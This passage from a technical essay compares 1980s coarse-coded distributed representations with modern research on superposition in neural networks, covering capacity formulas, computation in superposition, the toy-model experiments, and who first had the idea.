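| Adding | Weighted sum with a threshold | Nearly all | k log(α/P) |
| Adding | Search over all features together | Every one | k log(α/k) |

The rows do not all count the same kind of unit. An on/off unit holds at most one bit, but compressed sensing assumes each unit holds a real number of unlimited precision, which Hinton and colleagues warned against. Shi and colleagues note that N units with a range of −R to R and a resolution of δ have at most (1 + 2R/δ)^N distinguishable states. The search is also much harder for a network, because a single layer of weights and thresholds cannot do it in one step.

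### Vector symbolic architectures

Some models of reasoning, called *vector symbolic architectures*, store symbols in adding units. They represent each symbol by a random list of thousands of numbers and a collection of symbols by the sum of their lists. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analyses how accurately symbols can be read from such a sum. In its model, a recurrent network receives a sequence of symbols and transforms its whole state at each step, so the same symbol leaves a different trace at each position. To find the symbol at a given position, the network undoes the transformation, compares the result with all α patterns and chooses the best match.

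With random weights of +1 and −1, the correct pattern matches with a strength of N, and the other k − 1 symbols add noise of about √(Nk). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about √(N/k). Putting this into their approximation for accurate retrieval gives a chance of error for one symbol of about (α/2) e^(−N/4k), so

N ≈ 4k ln(α/2ε),

where ε is now the error allowed for one symbol. With 10,000 units and an alphabet of 27 characters, the network can hold a sequence of about 350 characters and recall each with 99 per cent accuracy. The number of units is again proportional to k and to the logarithm of α.

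Frady and colleagues estimated that such a network can hold at most about half a bit per neuron, and found that a network trained to choose its own patterns did no better. For comparison, the Bloom filter with a million symbols and 20 present stores 338 bits in 770 units, or 0.44 bits per unit. However, its units are only on or off, while those of the vector model hold sums of many terms.

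## What can other units compute from a coarse code?

The capacity formulas count the features that an observer could recover by checking the units. Inside a network, however, a pattern of activity matters only through its effect on other units. Each of these adds up the weighted activity it receives and compares the total with a threshold. Hinton and colleagues listed this dependence on other units as a major limitation of coarse coding. If a network has to convert the code back into finely tuned units before a feature can have the right effect, coarse coding saves no units.

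### Neighbouring features have similar effects

Suppose units with zones of radius r, spread evenly over a plane, all connect to one later unit. A dot turns on the units whose centres lie within r of it. The later unit's input is the sum of their weights, which is roughly proportional to the average weight over a disc of radius r around the dot. If r is 0.1, moving the dot by 0.01 replaces only about 6 per cent of the active units, so the input hardly changes unless some weights are very large.

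Hinton and colleagues concluded that coarse coding is useful only if the effect a feature should have is roughly the average of the effects its neighbours should have. They thought this condition nearly always holds for spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. For example, the right movement for reaching to a dot lies midway between the right movements for dots on either side. The scale at which the condition fails sets an upper limit on the size of the receptive fields.

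Suppose an alarm in the warehouse should ring when an intruder stands on either of two diagonally opposite squares in a two-by-two group, but not on the other two. A single threshold unit can't do this in groups where, as with the counting lamps, each lamp gives the same two readings for both diagonal pairs. The alarm's input is a weighted sum of the lamp readings, so its inputs for the two squares in each pair add up to the same total. If both inputs from the first pair exceed the threshold, at least one from the second must exceed it too. Each square still lights its own combination of lamps, so the information is there, but a weighted sum can't use it.

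The same property lets a network generalize. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from all the units in the pattern for chimpanzees. Gorillas share many of those units, so the network also expects gorillas to like onions, at least a little. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, the corrections cancel the changes to connections from units that all apes share, but not the changes to connections from units specific to chimpanzees. Transfer between unrelated items is called interference.

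### Why coarse codes become coarser

Hinton and colleagues also warned that coarseness tends to increase whenever coarse-coded representations interact. They did not explain the mechanism, but a simple case shows it. Suppose each unit in a second layer connects to the first-layer units whose centres lie within r of its own, and turns on if any of them is on. A dot up to r from a first-layer unit's centre turns that unit on, so the second-layer unit responds to dots up to 2r from its own centre. A third layer wired the same way would respond to dots up to 3r away.

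A higher threshold can reverse the spread. If a second-layer unit turns on only when at least half of its inputs are on, its zone shrinks to a radius of about 0.8r. But the right threshold depends on how many first-layer units are on, which changes with the number of dots and with any damage to the network. Hinton and colleagues suggested that each representation probably needs *lateral inhibition*, in which active units suppress others in the same layer, but left the details to further research. With lateral inhibition, only the most strongly driven units stay on, whatever the overall level of activity.

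### Telling words from non-words

Some tasks violate the averaging rule at every scale because the right answer depends on a combination of features. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with three-letter strings whose first letter is w or l, second is i or e, and third is g or r. Of the eight possible strings, only "wig" and "leg" are words. A single decision unit should turn on for those two and stay off for the rest.

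Suppose the network has one unit for each letter in each position. Every string then has its own pattern. But "wig" and "leg" together contain the same letters in the same positions as "weg" and "lig", so the two words give the decision unit the same total input as the two non-words, and it cannot accept both words while rejecting both non-words. The alarm had the same problem. The letter r is good evidence against a word, but w, l, i and e are no evidence on their own.

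The network succeeds if it has units for pairs of letters. Suppose one unit responds to "wi" and another to "le", each with a weight of +1 to the decision unit, and the unit for r has a weight of −1. With a threshold of 0.5, the decision unit turns on for "wig" and "leg", which each give it a total of 1. It stays off for "wir" and "ler", which give it 0, and for the other strings, which give it 0 or −1. The code is still distributed, because the "wi" unit is active for both "wig" and "wir". The Wickelfeatures in the past-tense network are combination units of the same general kind.

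The example proves that combinations are necessary, but not that they reduce the number of units, because with only two words, one unit per word would take fewer. Hinton and colleagues noted that it is hard to know in advance whether a task needs pairs, triples or larger combinations, and preferred to let a learning procedure find suitable units.

### Words and their meanings

The hardest mapping for a shared code is one with no regularity. For example, the spelling of a short word is almost no guide to its meaning, so similar patterns often need quite different effects. Hinton and colleagues showed that shared units can still implement such a mapping, and with fewer units than the obvious solution of one per word.

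Their network has three layers. Units in the bottom layer represent letters in particular positions, and units in the top layer represent elements of meaning, called *sememes*. Each *word-set unit* in the middle layer stands for a set of words, such as the four-letter words that start with "he" or the words with at least two t's. Each set must be definable by a simple test on a word's letters, which rules out sets such as "all words that mean nice". A word-set unit connects to every sememe that occurs in the meaning of any word in its set.

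When the network receives a word, the word's word-set units turn on. Each sememe unit's threshold adjusts to just below the number of active word-set units, so the sememe unit turns on only if every active word-set unit connects to it. All the correct sememes turn on, and sometimes a wrong one does too. To find how often, suppose each word turns on u word-set units, each word-set unit is turned on by w words, and a sememe is part of the meaning of a proportion p_m of words.

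- Take a sememe that is not part of the word's meaning, and one of the active word-set units. That unit serves w − 1 other words. The chance that none of them has the sememe is (1 − p_m)^(w−1), and in that case the unit does not connect to the sememe, which stays off.
- The unit therefore supports the wrong sememe with probability 1 − (1 − p_m)^(w−1).
- The sememe turns on only if all u active units support it, so the chance of a false positive is

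f = [1 − (1 − p_m)^(w−1)]^u.

If w is 1, the code is local and f is zero. With u = 40, w = 160 and p_m = 0.01, the chance that none of a word-set unit's other 159 words contains a given wrong sememe is 0.99^159, or about 0.20. The chance that all 40 units have at least one other word containing it is 0.80^40, or about 0.00012. There are w/u = 4 words per word-set unit, so 1,000 units could serve 4,000 words. If there were 1,000 sememes, a word would have ten on average, and about one word in nine would also activate a wrong sememe.

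The next table gives f for several other codes from the chapter, all with four words per unit.

| u (units per word) | w (words per unit's set) | f when p_m = 0.1 | f when p_m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.00016 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.000013 |
| 40 | 160 | 1.0 | 0.00012 |
| 100 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

Sharing works only if meanings are sparse, and very large word sets fail even then. The formula closely resembles the one for ghosts in a random-receptor memory. There, the patterns of k symbols overlap in the activity of the units, whereas here the meanings of w words overlap in the connections of each word-set unit. The best choice also follows the Bloom filter result, although this calculation is not in the chapter. For a given error rate, the number of words per unit is greatest when each word-set unit connects to about half the sememes, and is then

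w/u ≈ 0.48 / (p_m ln(1/f)).

For p_m = 0.01 and f = 0.00012, this comes to a little over five words per unit, with about 13 units per word and 70 words in each set.

The model applies to a network with no missing connections. If some were missing, a correct sememe could fall short of its threshold. The network would then need lower thresholds, which raise f, and more word-set units to bring f back down. Hinton and colleagues also describe a version in which each word-set unit vetoes the sememes that none of its words have. A missing veto connection does little harm because other units can veto the same sememe.

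### A network that learned twenty words

Hinton and colleagues also trained a network with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units. Its units switched on and off at random with probabilities that depended on their inputs, and the sememe units were connected to one another. Each of the 20 words had three letters and a random meaning that included each sememe with probability 0.2. After long training, the network produced exactly the right sememes 99.9 per cent of the time.

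Removing one word-set unit slightly raised the error rate for several words, whereas in a local code it would have destroyed a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which gave the exact meaning of another word. Connections among the sememes pull a noisy result towards a familiar meaning, which sometimes belongs to the wrong word. Hinton and colleagues compare these errors to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a person with brain damage may read "peach" as "apricot".

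They then added noise to all the connections of the word-set units, which reduced performance from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. The starting figure is lower because they made the network respond faster. The network relearned much faster than it had first learned when its performance was at the same level. Words they left out of the retraining also improved, because retraining on the other words removed noise from connections that all the words shared.

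The simulation is good evidence about damage and relearning, but it does not test whether a network can represent more features than it has units, because its 20 word-set units are enough to give each of the 20 words its own unit. The meanings were also too dense for the simple scheme to improve on one unit per word. With p_m = 0.2 and two words per unit, the formula gives a false-positive rate of at least 20 per cent, although trained weights and the connections among sememes could lower it.

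### The cost in connections

In a later chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), McClelland asked how many units and connections a network needs to do a given amount of work. He began with a network that David Willshaw had analysed, which associates input patterns directly with output patterns. Its units and connections are all either on or off. To learn a pair of patterns, the network turns on the connection from every active input unit to every active output unit. In recall, an output unit turns on if it receives a signal from all the active input units.

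Suppose there are N input units and N output units, and each pattern uses L of them at random. Each pair of patterns turns on L² of the N² connections. A wrong output unit comes on only if all L of its connections from the active inputs are on, which has probability 2^(−L) once half of all the connections are on. That point arrives after about

α ≈ 0.69 N²/L²

pairs. With N = 1,000 and L = 10, the network holds about 7,000 pairs and turns on an average of one wrong output unit at each recall. A local code, with one input unit for each pair, would hold 1,000.

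McClelland pointed out that a layer of hidden units, one for each pair, would need fewer connections than the Willshaw network. For 7,000 pairs, it would have 7,000 units with 20 connections each, or 140,000 connections in all, compared with a million. But each unit would have to be wired exactly right, and there would have to be enough units in advance for whatever pairs might turn up. He attributed the reduction to the hidden layer, not to its local coding, and thought coarse-coded hidden units could often do even better.

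Real neurons connect to only a limited number of others, which restricts how many pairs of patterns a network can store. McClelland considered storing a million pairs, with 1,000 active units in each pattern and errors on less than 1 per cent of units. A fully connected network needs about a million input and a million output units to do this. If each unit has only 1,000 outgoing connections, as he assumed some neurons have, the network can hold no more than about 150 pairs, however many units it has. With 10,000 connections it can hold about 15,000. He proposed avoiding this limit by adding layers that spread out each input's signals and gather them again for each output. With 1,000 connections per unit, this takes about two billion more units, or 20 per cent of the human cortex by his estimate.

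He also analysed a network that switches other networks' connections on and off so that they can process several patterns at once. Each control unit can switch a random group of connections, since one unit per connection would require far too many, about 10^12 for an associator of a million pairs. This turns on some connections that are not needed, which does no harm as long as no more than about half of all connections are on. The number of control units then depends only on the patterns in use, and is about 1.45kL² for k patterns at once, or 14.5 million with L = 1,000 and k = 10.

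Looking up several patterns at once is harder, because their activity overlaps. If a network with one unit for each letter in each position receives "sand" and "lane" together, all the units for "land" and "sane" are on too, so these words are ghosts: they seem to be present but aren't. McClelland estimated the average number of ghosts with the same calculation as for a Bloom filter. To keep that average below one, a network with 5,000 units and 10,000 known patterns can look up at most 21 patterns at once if each uses 1,000 units, or 120 if each uses 100. He concluded that simultaneous processing calls for sparse patterns and sharply tuned units, and that a network should probably use its central store of knowledge for one thing at a time.

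### Computing with features in superposition

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a larger version of the "wig" and "leg" problem. They start with α on/off features, of which at most k are present, and ask how many units a network needs to compute the AND of every pair. The AND of two features is a new feature that is present when both are. A network with one unit per pair needs about α²/2 units.

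The construction uses *rectified linear units*, whose output is their total input minus a threshold, or zero if that would be negative. Each unit connects to a random subset of the features with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1, so it is active when at least two of its features are present. A later unit computes whether a and b are both present by averaging the activity of the units connected to both.

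As an example with numbers that are not from their paper, suppose there are 1,000 features, five of them present, and 20,000 units that each connect to a given feature with probability 0.05. About 50 units connect to both a and b. If both features are present, the average activity of these units is about 1.15 and never below 1. If only one is present, the average is about 0.20, because some of the 50 units also connect to other features that are present. If neither is present, it is about 0.02. A threshold of 0.8 on this average therefore gives the right answer in almost every case for any of the 499,500 pairs, or about 25 ANDs per unit.

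For a fixed k and a fixed readout error, the number of units in the construction grows only as the eighth power of log α. This can still be large, and Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ α)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. If the inputs are also in superposition, the construction needs about √α units, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each unit also picks up errors from reading its inputs.

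Hänni and colleagues require a weighted sum to estimate each feature to within a small error on every permitted input. A threshold that separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it is not enough, because the gap between the two may be too narrow for later units to use. They prove that two features can each be separable by a threshold even though no single layer of rectified linear units makes their AND separable.

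### Why computing takes more units than storing

In the example above, each AND has about 50 readout weights of its own, for a total of 25 million. Adler and Shavit (2024) account for these weights in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They require the inputs, working units and outputs all to be in superposition, so that the next stage can use the result directly, and ask how many units it takes to compute α′ output features.

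Their lower bound comes from counting. A layer that only rearranges α features, turning each feature's pattern into another feature's pattern, can do so in α! ways. For one network design to carry out any of these rearrangements, each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(α!) bits, or about 18.5 million bits for a million features. A single N-by-N table of weights then needs N to be at least 4,300 with one-bit weights, or about 1,500 with eight-bit weights. By comparison, just storing which two of a million features are present takes about 77 on/off units with a 1 per cent chance of a ghost.

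The same argument covers lists of α′ pairwise ANDs. The weights need a number of bits proportional to α′ log α′, so with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers, N must grow at least as fast as √(α′ log α′). N units can therefore compute at most about N²/log N features, whereas the number they can store grows exponentially with N. The bound keeps the same form if the network is allowed to be wrong on a minority of inputs. It applies to almost every task in the family, though a few are easy, such as leaving every feature unchanged, which takes no computation.

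Adler and Shavit also found a construction that uses about √α′ log α′ units, which is close to the limit. The simplest case, in which each input feature belongs to only one AND, works as follows.

1. The network estimates each input feature by averaging the units in its pattern.
2. Each AND has its own random pattern of units, and both of its inputs connect to that pattern. With a threshold of 1, the pattern turns on only if both are present.
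3. A second average over the pattern removes most of the noise from overlapping patterns.
4. The network encodes the results in a new superposed pattern, and further thresholds turn small values into exact zeros.

The working network does not need a unit for every feature in the first and third steps, because the designer multiplies the weight tables together in advance. Input features that take part in many ANDs need a different method, closer to Hänni and colleagues' shared units. The construction is exact when at most two features are present. For k features it needs about k·2^k log α times as many units, much more than the proportional increase that storage requires.

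The limit resembles McClelland's result for his associator, which also performs arbitrary pairings and has a capacity of 0.69N²/L², so for patterns of a fixed size L its capacity grows as the square of N. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 on/off connections holds a million bits, which is enough to specify an arbitrary pairing of about 68,000 items. The Willshaw network can pair about 7,000 with one pattern present at a time. In both cases the number of connections limits computation, while the amount that can be stored at one moment depends only on the units.

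Errors can build up when a network computes in many steps, as they do when coarse codes interact. Hänni and colleagues insert a layer that cleans up the pattern after each step, which is roughly the role of lateral inhibition in the 1986 chapter. Networks of width N can then compute sparsely on about N^(3/2) features at every step, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on k. Adler and Shavit get closer to N² by restoring exact values at every stage. Thresholds can do this, but Borobia and colleagues note that weighted sums alone cannot.

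### Do networks learn to compute this way?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that the gap between storing and computing should put networks under strong pressure to compress their computation into as few neurons as possible. One much-discussed experiment seemed to show this compression, but its results turned out to have another explanation.

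Shi and colleagues review the dispute. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply the rectified linear function to each of 100 sparse features, and its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that each feature's target included a little of the other features, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and found that a network trained on squared error handled only half the features. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network spread its 50 units over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven units, and each unit contributed to ten to twelve features. In every pair of features they tested, moving one feature's activity onto the other's units changed the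 output to match.

A feature can be readable from a layer even if later units don't use it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights already makes every pairwise AND readable by a suitable weighted sum, so an experimenter can find an AND that the network never learned. To show that later units use a feature, the experimenter has to change the feature and see whether the network's output changes.

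## How closely does this work anticipate the superposition toy models?

The coarse-coding papers explain why a designer might let patterns overlap, but they leave open whether a network that learns its own code would do the same. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in networks small enough to understand completely. They wanted to know why many units in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. These *polysemantic* units make a network hard to interpret. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, they arise because the network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units.

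### Compressing features and getting them back

Each input to the toy network is a list x of α numbers, one for each feature. A feature has the value zero, meaning that it is absent, with probability S. Otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1. The density p is therefore 1 − S. The network multiplies the list by a table of weights W to get the activity of N units, with N smaller than α:

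h = Wx.

It then tries to recover the list from the units, using the same weights in reverse:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the pattern of feature i and holds N positive or negative weights. The matrix WᵀW lists the overlap of every pattern with itself and with every other. If it had ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, every feature would be recovered exactly, but that requires at least as many units as features. Nonzero entries off the diagonal are interference. The bias b adds a constant for each feature, and a negative bias works as a threshold because ReLU, the rectified linear function, sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighting each feature's error by an *importance* that the experimenter chooses.

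Elhage and colleagues first trained networks with 20 features and 5 units, with and without a ReLU, making each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. The linear version, without the ReLU, kept the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always present. As features became rarer, it represented more of them by letting their patterns overlap. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones kept their own until the features were very sparse.

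The reason is clearest when features are so rare that hardly any input contains more than one. Suppose only feature i is present. The readout for another feature j is then ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ), where Wⱼ·Wᵢ is the overlap between the two patterns. If the overlap is negative, the readout is zero and the interference adds no error. If it is positive but small, a slightly negative bias removes it. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign add to the error, and representing an extra feature is never worth the interference.

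### Two features on one unit

The smallest case has two features and one unit, and its losses have simple formulas. Elhage and colleagues compared three solutions: keep only one feature, keep only the other, or store both as opposites with W = (1, −1), which they call an *antipodal* pair. The figures below assume that both features are equally important. They follow from the paper's set-up but do not appear in it.

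- If the network drops one feature, the best it can do is to guess that feature's average value. The loss is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.
- If it stores them as opposites, the unit's activity is x₁ − x₂, and a feature that is present alone comes back exactly. If both are present, the larger comes back too small by the value of the smaller, and the smaller comes back as zero. Both errors equal the smaller value, whose average square is 1/6. Both features are present with probability p², so the loss is p²/3.

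At a density of 5 per cent, dropping a feature gives a loss of about 0.016, and sharing gives a loss of about 0.0008, roughly a twentieth as much. The two losses are equal at a density of 4/7 (about 57 per cent), and above that sharing is worse. If one feature is a tenth as important as the other, the losses are equal at 16 per cent.

At the crossing, the best weight for the extra feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice. They saw it both in the formulas and in trained networks. They trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the worst.

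In a comment accompanying the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature loss exactly for a network without a bias. He found a fourth solution, which appears when both features are dense and important. In it, both weights are about 0.7 and the unit stores the sum of the features without distinguishing them. He also found that some changes are gradual, while the switch between opposite and similar weights seems to be a true jump.

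### Four hundred features in thirty units

Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important features to networks with 30 units to see how the number of represented features depends on sparsity. A feature's pattern has length close to 1 if the feature is represented and close to 0 if it is dropped, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of features represented. Dividing 30 by that sum gives the number of dimensions per feature.

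This ratio fell as the features became sparser, but not smoothly. It levelled off at 1 and, over a wide range of sparsity, at 1/2, where the network stored about 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs. The total number of available features hardly mattered as long as it was much larger than 30. Doubling the number of units doubled the number of features represented.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself. This share is the squared length of the feature's pattern divided by the sum of the squared overlaps between its direction and all the patterns, including its own. The shares clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes.

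| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A large network combines many such groups at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own group. The shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of finding how charges that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere.

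Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated many of the main experiments with their own code and got matching results. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between phases look quite different with activation functions other than ReLU. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but thought its geometry might be specific to their toy model.

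### The nearest thing to a coarse code

In the networks described so far, the N units are simple sums that can take any value, so no unit has a special role. Elhage and colleagues also applied the ReLU to the units themselves, which makes it natural for features to line up with particular units. With ten features of decreasing importance and five units, the best solutions were as follows.

| Density p | Features represented | How the network represents them |
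|---|---|---|
| Above about 0.5 | 5 | One unit for each |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 | Three have their own units and three share two units |
| 0.15 | 7 | Two have their own units and five share three units |
| 0.12 | 7 | One has its own unit and six share four units |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 8 | All share the five units |
| Below 0.04 | 10 | Each has its own pair of units |

Five units have exactly ten pairs, so the last row is a coarse-coded symbol memory that uses every possible pattern of two units. Under the 1988 rule that a symbol is present if all its units are on, this memory has a guaranteed capacity of one symbol. Any two pairs together cover at least one other pair, so storing two symbols always creates a ghost. At a density of 4 per cent, about 6 per cent of inputs contain two or more features. The trained code therefore represents twice as many features as there are units, but under this rule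 it fails on those inputs. The actual failure rate is lower, because graded activity gives the readout more information than on/off units would.

The table shows the best of 1,000 networks at each setting, though Elhage and colleagues report that typical solutions were often similar. They also note that the ReLU on this network's units doesn't help it, and that the network would learn to bypass the ReLU if those units had biases.

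### The 1988 formula in terms of density

Rosenfeld and Touretzky called a memory sparse when only a small fraction of its symbols are present at once, but their formulas use the number present, k. The toy models use the fraction, p. Substituting k = pα into their formula for random receptors, N ≈ e k ln(α/P), makes the two comparable:

features per unit = α/N ≈ 1 / (e p ln(α/P)).

Neither paper contains this conversion. For their limit, Elhage and colleagues turned to compressed sensing, where recovering k features out of α takes at least of the order of k log(α/k) units. The same substitution gives

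α/N of at most the order of 1 / (p log(1/p)).

The table sets them side by side for 20 features present at once and a 1 per cent chance of a ghost.

| Repertoire α | Density p | Units by the 1988 formula | Features per unit | 1 / (p log₂(1/p)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 538 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 664 | 3 | 15 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 789 | 25 | 100 |

The limit in the last column leaves out a constant, so only its rate of growth can be compared with that of the 1988 formula. When the density falls tenfold, the 1988 formula gives about eight times as many features per unit, and the limit becomes five to seven times as large. In both, capacity grows almost in inverse proportion to density.

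At a density of 10 per cent, the coarse code needs more than twice as many units as a local one. With 20 features present, the two codes need the same number of units when the repertoire is about 600 features, a density of 3.3 per cent. According to the 1986 rule of Hinton and colleagues, coarse coding helps until a local code's units would be on about half the time. The 1988 memory loses its advantage at a much lower density because it is a simple scheme with a strict limit on errors.

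The figure of one half is the limit for the best possible on/off code. A feature that is present with probability p carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is the expression Hinton and colleagues applied to single units. Since N on/off units hold at most N bits, they can represent at most 1/H(p) independent features each. This ceiling is exactly 1 at p = 1/2, and for the three densities in the table it is about 2, 12 and 88. When p is small, the first term of H(p) is the larger one and the ceiling is close to 1/(p log₂(1/p)), the limit from compressed sensing. Elhage and colleagues mention this interpretation of their formula themselves. The 1986 chapter thus already contained the expression that governs the tradeoff, though its writers used it to compare codes and did not derive a capacity from it.

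The 1988 formula has α/P inside the logarithm where the newer limit has 1/p. The difference comes from the definition of an error. P is the chance of a ghost anywhere in the repertoire, so a larger repertoire has to meet a stricter standard for each symbol. Suppose the designer instead allows a fixed number of ghosts, ε, for every feature present. The average number of ghosts is about α e^(−N/(ek)), and setting this equal to εk gives

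α/N ≈ 1 / (e p ln(1/(εp))).

With one ghost for every 20 features present and a density of 0.1 per cent, the memory represents about 37 features per unit, whatever the size of the repertoire. At a given sparsity, the number of features the toy networks represented was also proportional to their number of units.

### What carried over and what was new

Hinton and colleagues argued that features can share broadly tuned units because several units together can identify a feature precisely, even though each one narrows it down only a little. Elhage and colleagues describe the same idea as the root of the superposition hypothesis. In their version, the other units active at the same time make clear what a polysemantic unit means.

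The two works also agree on how sharing fails. "Toy Models of Superposition" warns that if features are less sparse than the code allows for, several different combinations of features can explain the same activity. The six-unit memory, in which storing A and B produces the same activity as storing G and H, is an example.

Thresholds also filter out interference in both networks. In the 1986 network that maps words to meanings, the thresholds change with the amount of activity, whereas the toy network learns one fixed bias for each feature, suited to the density of its training data.

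The set-ups differ in several respects.

| | Coarse-coded memories of the 1980s | Toy models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the patterns | A designer or chance | Training |
| Value of a feature | Present or absent | Absent, or anything from 0 to 1 |
| Importance | The same for all | Can differ |
| Features present at once | A set number, k | Each present with probability p |
| Measure of error | A ghost anywhere in the repertoire | Average squared error |
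| Features that do not fit | Every feature has a pattern | The network can drop some |

The most important difference is where the patterns come from. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with shared units on 20 words, but it had 20 units for them, so it did not need to share. Rosenfeld and Touretzky started with random patterns and swapped symbols between units to even out the overlaps, a simple kind of optimization toward a goal they chose in advance. In the toy models, training does not reward overlap itself, and features overlap only when that lowers the error.

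Unlike the 1988 memories, the toy networks can also drop features, so training determines how many they represent. The designer of a 1988 memory who wants 400 symbols gives each one a pattern and finds out how many can be present at once. A toy network with 30 units may represent 30 features, or 60, and drop the others.

This freedom accounts for the abrupt transitions, which have no counterpart in the coarse-coding papers. A coarse-coded memory keeps the same code even as the chance of a ghost rises steeply near its capacity, whereas in the toy models the best code itself changes. In one experiment, five features in two dimensions formed a pentagon at a density of 5 per cent. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, the others moved into the space it had occupied. Once it was about two and a half times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the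 other four as two antipodal pairs.

The regular geometry in the toy models is also new. The closest earlier idea is the bounded overlap scheme, which limits how many units any two patterns can share. All overlap counts as harmful in that scheme, and none can be negative because its patterns are sets of on/off units. Much of the structure in the toy models comes from the difference between harmful positive overlap and harmless negative overlap.

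The earlier work comes closer to the toy models on features that do not occur independently. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks in which some features always appeared together and others never did. The networks represented features that always appeared together in perpendicular directions where there was room, and features that never did in opposite directions. Rosenfeld and Touretzky had considered the second case in 1988, writing that a designer who knew two symbols would never be stored together could put both in the same pool of units. The reasoning is the same, since features that never occur together can share resources without interfering with each other. But they treated this as an example of useful prior knowledge and did not work out how much it would save.

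### Who had the idea first?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and pointed to compressed sensing and to work on distributed codes in neuroscience and deep learning. They did claim to give the first clear demonstration that it occurs in neural networks.

Elhage and colleagues changed their account of where the idea of superposition came from between versions of *Toy Models of Superposition*. The original version names the study of polysemantic units, which led to the superposition hypothesis. It also names work by Cheung and colleagues in 2019 on storing several complete models in one set of weights. In the later version, Elhage and colleagues write that the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks is work by Arora and colleagues on *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words in language models. Arora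 and colleagues suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings may be a sum of separate embeddings, one for each meaning. They extended this to a large stock of "atoms of discourse", with each word using only a few.

This history is reasonable for superposition in learned, real-valued representations, but it starts about thirty years too late for the general idea. Hinton wrote in 1981 that there can be many more discriminable features than units if the features are sparse, and by 1988 there was a formula for the number of features.

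Elhage and colleagues also wrote that, unlike the neuroscience literature they had encountered, their work treats the chance that features occur together as a central concept. They argued that a network that represents one item at a time can tolerate extreme superposition, but one that may need to represent everything at once should avoid it.

This is a fair description of much of neuroscience, but not of connectionism. In neuroscience, Thorpe's coloured shapes illustrate how to encode one object, and most of the work on tuning width considers a single stimulus. In connectionism, the 1986 chapter relates the size of receptive fields to the spacing between features that are present together, and says that coarse coding works only if features are sparse. In 1985, Sullins simulated how many points could be present at once. Rosenfeld and Touretzky consider the ability to represent several items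 at once the main advantage of coarse-coded memories, and they recommend local codes for memories that are not sparse. They therefore describe the same two extremes as Elhage and colleagues.

The 1980s papers did not model each feature as appearing independently with a given probability, though they did use probability in places. For example, Rosenfeld and Touretzky compared one large memory with two small ones by calculating how a random set of symbols would divide between the two small memories.

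### Superposition as a definition of distribution

The word "superposition" was already in use in this field in 1991, when the philosopher Tim van Gelder surveyed the many uses of "distributed representation" and proposed superposition as what they should have in common. As LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises his view, two concepts are superposed if a system uses the same resources, such as the same units or set of weights, to represent both. Superposition comes in degrees because the two representations may share only some of their resources. Van Gelder considered coarse coding an important case of distribution but wanted a stronger definition. In the abstract of his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, he likewise calls semantic superposition the essence of distribution, meaning that a system represents many contents over the same space.

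Van Gelder's concept of superposition is broader than the one in the toy models. For Elhage and colleagues, a representation is in superposition only if it has more features than dimensions. Suppose ten units represent ten features, each as a pattern spread over all the units and at right angles to the others. Van Gelder would count the features as superposed because they use the same resources. Elhage and colleagues would not, because a weighted sum can recover each feature exactly. A Hopfield network would also count as superposed only for van Gelder, since it keeps all its memories in one set of weights but can store far fewer of them than it has units.

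Superposition in the 2022 sense is always superposition to some degree in van Gelder's sense, because if there are more features than units, at least two features must share a unit.

LibreTexts objects that his definition does not separate connectionist models from traditional ones, since a semantic network that describes concepts by shared properties also uses the same elements for many concepts. *Distributed vs. local representation* suggests that it may be a mistake to define distribution by how items correspond to resources at all. The definition still matters for credit because it shows that by 1991 the word already described several contents sharing the same units. The toy models narrowed its meaning and added a measurable condition.

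### Composition against superposition

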